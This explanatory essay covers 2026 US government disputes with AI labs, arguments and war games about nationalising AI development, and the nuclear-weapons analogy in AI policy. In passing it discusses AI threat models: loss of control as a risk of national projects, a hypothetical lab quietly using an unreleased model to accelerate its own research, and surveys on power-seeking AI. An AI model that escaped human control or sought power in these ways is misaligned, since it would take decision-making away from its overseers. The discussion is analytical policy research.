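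The Pentagon dispute probably began as bargaining and turned into punishment, with different officials wanting different things. Lin also saw a split, with Michael still working on a deal while his superiors made a public example of the company. The June order was more likely a hurried security decision that officials then used to obtain lasting commitments. This reading of the June order is less certain because that dispute ended by agreement and left mostly letters and press statements, while the Pentagon case produced emails and sworn statements.

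### What the government could and could not compel

The Commerce Department stopped two models within hours with a letter to Anthropic. The company withheld products it wanted to sell, so this was a clear case of the state directing a lab's actions. It is much better documented than the encryption request reported in December. The delay to GPT-5.6 was probably another case of the state directing a lab.

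The Pentagon had less success in changing Anthropic's terms. It persuaded the company to drop most of its restrictions, but not the last two, even by threatening billions of dollars of its revenue. Anthropic couldn't make the Pentagon keep buying, either, because Anthropic couldn't switch off the models that the military had already installed, and rivals were ready to replace it.

Neither dispute shows the government choosing what Anthropic built. The Pentagon wanted different rules for using existing models, and Commerce restricted models the company had already finished. The new filter for Fable came closest to a government-driven change in the technology. Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future models could have a larger effect, depending on what officials ask for and whether they threaten new controls when the company objects.

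Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether the Act could force a lab to supply a model on the government's terms. An order to train a new model, such as one that never refuses a military request, would be a much stronger form of control but harder to enforce, since the government would depend on researchers who might quit or work slowly.

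Anthropic is also an unusual company to generalise from. It was founded around concerns about AI safety, has plenty of revenue outside government, and was willing to sue. A smaller lab might have given in before the deadline, and a lab that agreed with the Pentagon would have had no reason to refuse. Quiet agreements rarely produce court records, so the public mostly sees cases where private pressure failed.

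Both disputes took place under one administration, within about five months, so they can't show how often officials make such demands, how other labs usually respond, or whether a different president would use the same powers. They also can't show whether Anthropic's politics made its treatment harsher, because no other lab publicly refused the same demand.

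## Arguments and simulations about governments taking over AI development

The US government did not take control of Anthropic's research in either of their 2026 disputes, but some writers expect it to go much further as AI improves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out an early, full version of this argument in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. In his scenario, the leading labs "voluntarily" merge, Congress spends trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

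The argument that governments will take over AI development depends on four premises: advanced AI will determine military power, states don't leave such power in private hands, governments will notice in time, and they have the means to act. Even if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were true, the chance of all four being true would be only about 41%.

### Will AI decide military power?

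Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, when a lead of a few months could decide a war. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024).

Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require AI to increase military power in a sudden leap, because rivals could match gradual gains or interfere before the leader got far ahead. AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Otherwise, even a country with far better AI couldn't safely attack a rival whose surviving missiles could destroy the attacker's cities.

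The best reason to doubt this premise is that most general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, spread gradually through economies and armies. Aschenbrenner replies that AI will soon do AI research, compressing a decade of progress into a year. Nobody can settle this from past cases, because no earlier technology could improve itself. But officials can act without being sure that AI will win wars, as the June export order on Fable 5 showed.

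### Do states leave such power in private hands?

Aschenbrenner says that letting a start-up develop superintelligence would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He argues that a chief executive with a superintelligent system could overthrow the government, and that no government that understood this risk would accept it.

However, the United States has often relied on private companies to make decisive weapons. Boeing built the B-29 bomber, which cost more to develop than the atomic bomb, and later used that experience to build airliners. Aschenbrenner accepts this history and expects the labs' relationship with the Pentagon to be something like Boeing's. He points out that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. A lab would have the finished model on its own servers.

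Unlike bombers, frontier models also have hundreds of millions of civilian users. A government that took them over would have to run a consumer business or close it, and either choice would anger many voters and investors.

Grogan suggests that a state can protect itself against a company withdrawing a model or changing its terms by holding a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A copy would be enough for a military that wants a dependable tool, but not for a government that fears what a lab might build next, because the copy would soon be out of date and the lab would still have its researchers.

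### Will governments notice in time?

Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy, and then to act all at once. American officials dismissed Covid in early 2020, but within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The government took longer to commit to the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but Enrico Fermi initially got only $6,000 for his research, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months in 1941. The full effort started that December, more than two years after Einstein's letter.

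A two-year delay could be too long for AI. Wasil and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency in which a company uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research about tenfold. Some employees are worried but don't know whom in government to tell. The White House's review framework might miss a case like this because it covers models close to release, and the danger would begin when the company used the model internally.

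The best evidence that governments will notice is the encryption case, in which the labs themselves reportedly went to the NSA and CAISI. It shows that officials can learn about unreleased work quickly if the company wants them to.

### Do governments have the means?

The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and gives the president some control over the distribution of scarce materials and services. Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that officials might use the Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would give the government a monopoly without owning a lab.

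A lab could not easily escape a government takeover by moving abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* explains that the president can use emergency economic powers, without a vote in Congress, to block transfers of money, equipment and model weights to other countries.

It is much less clear that a full takeover under these laws would survive a legal challenge. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that lawyers dispute such a broad use of the Defense Production Act. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $380 billion in February 2026, more than a third of annual US defence spending.

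Courts are slow, though, so a president could probably stop a lab's work for weeks even with weak legal authority. But running the lab for years would require money from Congress and researchers willing to stay.

### From oversight to ownership

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay, argues that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it, and that the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control. Soft nationalisation means gaining that control gradually through contracts and rules. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalisation" can obscure the real question of who makes the decisions.

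| Form of control | What the government does | In the United States by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Tests models, places inspectors in labs | Voluntary testing, with no resident inspectors |
| Contracts | Pays for models or joint research | Pentagon agreements with several labs |
| Limits on customers | Decides who may use a model | The June export order |
| Limits on development | Approves large training runs | A reported request to pause encryption research |
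| A share of the company | Buys or receives stock | Proposed by Trump and others |
| A say in management | Appoints directors or executives | None at a frontier lab |
| Merger by contract | Combines labs in a joint project | None |
| Full ownership | Takes over the company and its staff | None |

Forms lower in the table do not always give the government more power. A small shareholding might come with no votes, while the June export order took effect within hours.

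Proposals for state ownership have so far had little to do with security. On 2 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that the shares would go into a public fund with voting rights and board seats. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to make the public partners in the AI "revolution". Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that he was still considering it in October.

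In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue for public ownership if investors abandon the companies. If the state does end up owning part of a lab, as the security argument predicts, it may be to share profits or rescue a failing company rather than for security.

### What executives say officials want

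Lichtenberg reports that Sam Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake in OpenAI before Bernie Sanders announced his bill. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a public fund. This would cost OpenAI much less than the Sanders bill, and might make officials more reluctant to harm a company the government partly owned.

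Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, was more alarmed. "I've been telling them for six months we're going to be nationalized," he said of his conversations with other executives. He blamed companies that boast about replacing workers with AI, so his main worry was angry voters. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave the United States with Chinese-style social controls. Adam Thierer objects more generally, arguing in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for political control.

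Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, said in interviews in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him not to fund such companies. He said the officials told him at meetings in Washington that spring that the government intended to work with two or three large companies and control them closely. When he objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public, he said, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the nuclear era and could do the same again.

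Andreessen didn't name the officials in those interviews, and he had reasons to describe them unfavourably. He had endorsed Trump, and his firm would lose money if the government shut start-ups out. The administration's published policy also looks quite different from what he described. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their plans and safety tests, but it did not ban competitors. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being, which fits poorly with a plan to hand AI to three companies.

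Andreessen may still have reported a real conversation accurately. An official who expected that only a few companies could afford frontier training might have sounded as though the government planned to choose them. Andreessen's account is some evidence that people in the administration had discussed close control, but it's weak evidence that the president or his senior advisers had decided on it.

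### The case for and against a single national project

Security is the most common reason for wanting a single project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Aschenbrenner thinks only the government can provide the vetting, monitoring and physical protection needed to keep them out. Katzke and Futerman reply that even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. A single site would also give spies and saboteurs a more valuable target.

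A government project could also end the race among American companies. If safety tests gave a worrying result, its leaders could delay the next training run by three months without losing to a domestic competitor. A lab that paused alone might fall behind. But the project would still be racing China, and Aschenbrenner wants it to win. He also admits he is "not confident" the government would handle the safety decisions competently.

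Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with light regulation of private companies. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a project and high under light regulation, because a project would keep dangerous models from spreading. But they rate the risks of war and permanent authoritarian rule as high under a project and middling under light regulation. They consider loss of control a high risk in both cases. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers at an institute that favours an international halt, and don't come from a statistical model.

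Concentrated power is a problem even if the AI works as intended. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat foreign armies would also help the few people who control it stage a coup at home. Aschenbrenner thinks this is a better argument against private labs than against government control. He notes that the American armed forces could already seize power, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented it for centuries. However, those protections depend partly on leaders needing other people to carry out their orders, and an AI that obeyed every command would remove much of that protection.

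Hastings-Woodhouse tries to design a project that avoids this. Drawing on interviews with experts, she proposes a board of technical specialists with legal power to approve or block new training runs. Technical staff could call an emergency pause and raise objections through a protected channel. Urgent warnings would travel through a system modelled on one that American intelligence set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The design would do more to help a well-meaning president hear bad news than to restrain one who wanted to misuse the project, since someone would still have to enforce the board's decisions against the president.

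A national project might also provoke the attack it was meant to deter. If Chinese leaders believed that American superintelligence would neutralise their nuclear weapons, they would have a strong reason to sabotage or bomb the data centres before the project finished. Good American security would strengthen that reason, because China could no longer hope to keep up by stealing the research. Katzke and Futerman see only three situations in which China would not respond this way. China might not recognise how important superintelligence is, the project might stay secret, or China might think it could win the race itself. They consider secrecy unlikely at this scale, and if China did not recognise superintelligence's importance, the United States would have much less reason to race.

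They model the choice between racing and restraint as a game with illustrative payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back. Its expected payoff from restraint is 10*p*, and from racing it is 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better when

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

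which means *p* has to be above one ninth, or about 11%. With these payoffs, even a fairly suspicious government should hold back.

The result depends heavily on the value of being the sole winner. If that value were 9 instead of 2, holding back would make sense only if a country thought its rival at least 50% likely to do the same. If it were more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman think winning is worth little because the winner risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Someone who thinks those risks are small will value winning much more, and the game can't settle that disagreement, though it makes it clearer. Leaders may also value victory more than their citizens do, because they would hold the power.

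### What war games can show

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop AI. Players choose research and policies over several turns, and facilitators decide what happens. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described the results, drawing on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years with players from government, industry and universities. Katzke and Futerman cite the games as evidence that countries falling behind in a race regularly turn to military conflict.

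The account relies on what facilitators noticed, so it can't give a percentage for how often players moved to state control. The games also weren't independent trials, because the same designers wrote the rules and the facilitators could affect which options seemed realistic. Even if governments had taken over companies in all 43 games, that might have reflected the rules more than how the US government would behave.

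RAND, an American policy research institute, has run exercises called *Infinite Potential* in which participants, including officials, play the president's senior national security advisers. In one scenario they must respond to deadly cyberattacks and work out whether an AI is responsible. The exercises are useful for finding out which agencies would disagree and what information they would lack, but they are a poor test of whether the government would take over a lab, because the players have gathered specifically to decide what the government should do.

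Players can also seize a company without risking the lawsuits, frightened investors or election losses that restrain real officials. Years of events pass in an afternoon, which makes dramatic action more tempting. A better experiment would run the same scenario many times with randomly chosen teams and change one fact between runs, such as whether China had stolen a model. If teams took control much more often after a theft, that would be decent evidence that theft affects the decision, but it wouldn't show how often real governments would act.

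### Checking "AI 2027" against 2026

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, describes close cooperation between the US government and a fictional leading lab called OpenBrain. They based it partly on about 25 role-playing exercises, so it shares some of the weaknesses of the war games. But unlike a war game, it contains predictions with specific dates, which can be compared with events.

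| Step in the scenario | Scenario date | Events by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China begins merging its AI research under state direction | Mid-2026 | The state has taken a stake in DeepSeek and restricted travel, but the main labs still compete |
| The Pentagon begins contracting directly with the leading lab | Late 2026 | It did so with OpenAI in June 2025 |
| The leading lab keeps its best model from the public and shows it to officials | Early 2027 | Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, and the NSA was soon using it |
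| The president uses the Defense Production Act to give one lab its rivals' computing power | After 2026, in one of two endings | Hegseth threatened to use the Act for a different purpose |

*AI 2027* placed Pentagon contracts and the withholding of a powerful model later than they happened. It also seems to have been wrong about a merger in China, unless one is happening in secret. In its "slowdown" ending, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the government uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five trailing AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

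In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* counted 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and noted that risks were arriving before the capabilities expected to cause them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's own team at AI Futures Project, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. These scores cover many subjects besides government, and some matches depend on a generous reading. For example, Mythos resembles the scenario's withheld model, but the fictional model was also doing much of its developer's research.

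The reasons for government involvement also differed. In the scenario, officials move closer to OpenBrain as its AI speeds up research and China steals a model. The real disputes of 2026 were over contract terms and Fable's safeguards against hacking. Co-author Scott Alexander came closest to the real cause in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he predicted "intense pressure for government to step in" once AI mastered cyberwarfare, though he did not expect full nationalisation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he later credited the scenario with predicting "something like the fight over Fable". The claim is fair if he means a government suddenly asserting its power over a lab, but the scenario's government mostly works with its leading lab.

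FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had expected AI to progress more slowly than in the scenario, partly because it expected governments to intervene. A year later, one of its forecasters found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality. So far, governments have delayed releases by days or weeks and reportedly paused one line of research, which is much less than a serious slowdown of the whole field.

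Aschenbrenner's main prediction is still open. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* found growing national security involvement in 2026 but no government AGI project. A merger of the labs by the end of 2028 looks unlikely, because several are close to the frontier, each has powerful investors, and the White House has preferred voluntary reviews and occasional orders. But Aschenbrenner expected the government to hesitate until a frightening event changed its mind, as happened with Covid, so the absence of a project in 2026 is only weak evidence against his prediction.

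## How researchers and politicians compare AI with nuclear weapons

People who agree on little else in AI policy often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but for very different purposes. Aschenbrenner modelled his idea for a government AGI project on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman used the same history to argue against such a project.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

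*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for "artificial intelligence" alongside terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then added works cited by those she had selected. Each work had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance and explicitly use the nuclear example. She excluded works that made no recommendations or discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory closely enough.

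She sorted the works by the problem they address:

- **The early years of a technology.** Some authors study the years around the first atomic bomb. One of them, Toby Ord, concludes from the Manhattan Project's leaks that AI developers can't put off safety work until just before they succeed and trust secrecy to keep rivals away in the meantime.
- **Strategy between rival states.** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. In their version, rivals deter each other from a dash for superintelligence by threatening each other's AI infrastructure.
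- **International institutions.** Many authors consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Most of them stress that software is much harder to monitor than uranium.
- **Safety rules within a country.** These works borrow from the regulation of nuclear power stations, including accident reports and rules on who pays for a disaster.

Hatz's main finding is that several uses of the analogy don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Nuclear strategy gives researchers a vocabulary for describing rivalry between states, and they can also learn from nuclear policies that failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance and rejected it. Any AI treaty that freezes the leading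 state's advantage could fail for the same reason, even though AI is software.

A third use of the comparison is to make radical ideas about AI respectable, since governments once seriously discussed giving up control of nuclear weapons. This is the weakest of the three uses, because those governments decided to keep control.

Hatz's finding is an answer to critics who dismiss the analogy just because the technologies differ. But it means that the 43 works provide little support for the strong claim that AI is the same kind of strategic object as the bomb. She reports that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses, though they see a risk of an arms race in military AI.

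Hatz looked only for works that used the analogy, so her sample can't show how popular it is among researchers. Someone who considered the analogy useless would have had little reason to write such a work. She also searched only in English, so the review provides almost no evidence of how Chinese or Russian scholars compare the two technologies.

Researchers sometimes compare AI with nuclear weapons because the comparison is convenient. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that it relies on the comparison because people in AI already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence and because using several analogies would have fragmented the argument. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) limits the comparison to consequences, such as irreversible failures, and notes that AI spreads much faster than nuclear weapons.

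### How often the press describes AI as a race

*Mainframes*, a 2020 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made the first substantial count of language that describes AI as a competition. It covered more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. Such descriptions grew in number, but their share of AI articles peaked in 2015. The Americans who most often used them to argue for a change in policy came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Pentagon.

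A year later, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched a much larger archive, covering 2012 to 2020, for *Contending Frames*. They found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, 1,702 uses of competition language and 480 uses of language about killer robots. Competition language appeared 728 times in 2020 alone, but that was about 1.3% of the year's AI articles, almost the same share as for the whole period. Most of the increase therefore came from journalists writing more about AI.

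These counts are a poor measure of how often people compare AI with nuclear weapons. The researchers counted mentions of AI within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" and "competition". They deliberately included rivalry between companies, and the search could also have picked up mentions of a student programming contest. The biggest source of competition language was PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases.

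Nobody seems to have repeated the count since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. More recent studies examine fewer texts in more detail. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on three newspapers in which comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change were a common theme. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found three recurring beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI promotes American values. Nvidia's chief scientist told senators that the "AI genie" was already out of the bottle. People have long said the same of nuclear weapons, but governments still tried to stop them from spreading. In the AI hearings, by contrast, Leach found industry witnesses arguing against limits on the grounds that AI was inevitable.

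### What politicians and companies use the comparison for

Some people use the comparison to convey how severe the risks of AI could be. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement compares the size of the dangers but doesn't cover whether nuclear policies would work for AI. It drew attention to safety researchers' cause. Critics suspected that it also benefited the executives by making their products sound powerful, but that can't explain why academics with nothing to sell also signed.

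Eight days before the statement, OpenAI's leaders had proposed an international agency like the IAEA to inspect the most powerful future systems. In the same post, they argued that less capable models should not need licences or audits. This would have suited OpenAI, since its current products would probably have escaped the rules and its rivals would have faced inspection later. The proposal wasn't purely self-serving, though, because OpenAI would have faced inspection too.

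People who want a national programme more often use the Manhattan Project as their model. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. Such a programme would bring large contracts to technology companies, and one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised Palantir's chief executive.

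A year later, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department runs the mission, and some of the department's laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, date from the Manhattan Project. The mission combines government supercomputers and scientific data to build AI systems for research in areas such as energy and materials. According to the description of the podcast episode *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession*, Trump and the department have repeatedly called American AI development "Manhattan Project 2.0".

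The Genesis Mission is quite different from what the commission proposed. It aims to speed up science in general, and it works with private AI companies without taking them over. A comparison with the Manhattan Project is therefore a poor guide to what a programme will do. The comparison does help officials ask for money, because an executive order can't provide new funds and Congress is more likely to pay for something that sounds like winning a war.

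People on both sides of the debate about state control of the labs also use nuclear history. Aschenbrenner's June 2024 line about Uber and the atomic bomb helps anyone who wants security agencies to have more power, while Andreessen's story about classified physics, from later that year, helps investors in start-ups that those agencies might shut out.

Members of Congress use the looser phrase "arms race" to argue for very different policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that Republican Brett Guthrie said there was an arms race with China while promoting a bill to let the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries. His colleague Andy Barr cited the race to call for more coal power, and Democrat Gregory Meeks used it to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. If the same premise supports all three policies, it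 is little help in choosing between them. Republican Blake Moore worried that people kept talking about winning the race without saying how.

AI companies benefit when voters see their success as a national interest. In Cheddar's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane says that either the United States or China will build "the global rails of AI". A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that many prominent promoters of the idea of a US-China race profit from it through investments or lighter regulation, and that the real race is among mostly American companies.

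A claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it, and people's interests don't always predict what they say. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names CSET among the groups that apparently shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race. Yet CSET warned in a 2020 study that the arms-race story "obscures more than it reveals".

### Whether talk of an arms race lowers safety standards

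In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies use the language of an arms race to escape the kind of safety standards that the nuclear arms race produced. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, wanted numerical limits on risk. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought engineers should measure the risks and a democratic society should decide how much to accept.

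According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies now cite competition with China as a reason for the military to adopt AI quickly, and they replace precise standards with vague ones. Under a common engineering standard, the most reliable class of safety system must fail no more than about once in every 10,000 times it is needed. By contrast, an AI company might promise only that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving an acceptable probability.

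Some technical terms have also changed meaning. A "safety case" is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI labs use the term for much looser claims about a model in general. An officer approving a targeting tool might believe it has met a military standard even though nobody has tested it for that job. Khlaaf and Myers West expect this to weaken the American military, because unreliable models would make mistakes and give enemies new ways to attack.

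They make a good case that the standards are vague, but a weaker one that talk of an arms race is the cause. Nobody knows how to calculate a failure rate for a general-purpose model across millions of different uses, so the standards might be vague even without a rival in China. The nuclear history also fits their account less well than they suggest. Starr published his best-known work on acceptable risk in 1969, more than two decades after the first bomb. In the hurry to make plutonium in the 1940s, the American plant at Hanford released large amounts of radioactive iodine over the surrounding area. That supports their view that races lower standards, but also suggests the strict standards came after the most frantic part of the race.

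Defenders of the labs could reply that general tests of a model's abilities lead to restrictions, as they did with Mythos. Fear of foreign rivals can also raise standards, as when Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards after the June 2026 export order. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) questioned the assumption that a country must choose between safe AI and a lead over its rivals.

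This reply works better for public releases than for military use, and Khlaaf and Myers West's main concern is military use. A test of a model's hacking ability doesn't show whether it can tell a tank from a school bus. Fear of a rival probably makes officials stricter about who can get a model but more relaxed about how well it must work before their own side uses it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this argument. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These results come from exploratory analyses of an artificial game, which tested the pressure of a race rather than the words people use to describe it. If officials behave the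 same way, telling them they are losing would do more harm than telling them they are in a race.

### Whether the comparison changes opinions

The closest experiment on language is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey of Americans that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in January 2019. They told all participants that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read that the United States must stay ahead of China. Others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quote from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking.

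Only the message quoting Musk had a clear effect, a 27% drop in agreement that the country should invest more in military AI. The Hawking message also warned of war but barely changed people's views, so the effect may have depended on the wording or the speaker. Because every participant had heard about an arms race, the experiment can't show the effect of the phrase "arms race".

Politicians may respond differently from the public. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Compared with emails that only described the think tank, those that told a story increased engagement by 34%, and those with expert information by 28%. Emails about ethics increased engagement as much as emails about the economy. However, engagement with an email doesn't show how a legislator would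 vote, and the study didn't compare AI with nuclear weapons.

American voters don't seem to think the AI race outweighs all other concerns. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a March 2025 poll of 2,299 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if those rules made American companies less competitive. A majority also wanted the United States to keep its lead.

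No published experiment seems to have tested whether comparing AI with nuclear weapons changes people's minds. Researchers could run one cheaply by giving everyone the same facts about AI and randomly assigning each person a comparison with nuclear weapons, a comparison with electricity or no comparison. Until someone does, researchers can only infer the comparison's effect on policy from what politicians say, and politicians may choose the comparison after they choose the policy.

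## Where the comparison with nuclear weapons holds and where it fails

In an argument from analogy, two things share some features and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. The argument is only as good as the link between the shared features and the further one. Inspectors can find the plutonium that goes into nuclear weapons because it is radioactive, not because the weapons are very dangerous. So even if AI is also very dangerous, it doesn't follow that inspectors can find it.

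Differences between nuclear weapons and AI should also be judged by how much they matter to a particular policy, because the comparison can support one policy but not another. For example, governments built the first atomic bombs, while companies build frontier AI. This difference matters a great deal for a plan that relies on state secrecy, but very little for whether a rival could destroy the buildings where the work happens.

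### Comparing the features

The table compares nuclear weapons and frontier AI on eight features. The last column covers biotechnology, which some critics of the nuclear comparison prefer.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Two destroyed cities in 1945 | Proven for hacking, predicted for mass death | Natural pandemics show what is possible |
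| Origin | Governments | Mostly companies | Universities and companies |
| Purpose | War, with nuclear power as a relative | Almost any mental work | Medicine, farming and research |
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Few, apart from some dangerous samples |
| Copying and theft | A thief with the design still needs the material | A stolen file works on any suitable chips | Organisms copy themselves |
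| Visibility | Sensors detect test explosions worldwide | Data centres are visible, but their calculations are not | A weapons laboratory can look like any other |
| Expert agreement | Broad since 1945 | Deep disagreement about the worst risks | Broad on pandemics, less so on risky experiments |
| Acting on its own | No | Yes, to a growing extent | It can spread and evolve, but not plan |

The critics' strongest arguments are about purpose and scarce inputs. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that even a crude, old bomb transforms a country's position, so it makes sense to stop a country from getting its first one. AI's value rises gradually with its performance, so a country that can't get the best model can gain most of the benefit from a slightly older one. The article accepts that superintelligence might be more like the bomb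 if it gave its creator a lasting lead. Its objection is therefore much stronger against nuclear-style control of ordinary models than of superintelligence.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which a country has enough AI. Rivals might therefore struggle to agree on a ceiling. In practice, though, the United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons after they had enough, and the Cold War arms race produced well over 50,000 of them.

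Theft is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons because it can erase a lead much faster. Soviet spies had a description of the American plutonium bomb by mid-1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build reactors, make plutonium and test a bomb of its own. A country that stole a frontier model's weights would have a working model as soon as it loaded them onto enough chips.

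Critics also point to the lack of agreement about the danger. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the British policy institute Chatham House, wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear weapon could do. This compares AI before any catastrophe with nuclear weapons after one. In 1939 physicists disagreed about whether a bomb was practical, and governments were slow to start building one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. Such disagreement makes a treaty less likely, because governments rarely accept burdensome limits to prevent a danger they doubt, but it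 doesn't show that the danger is small.

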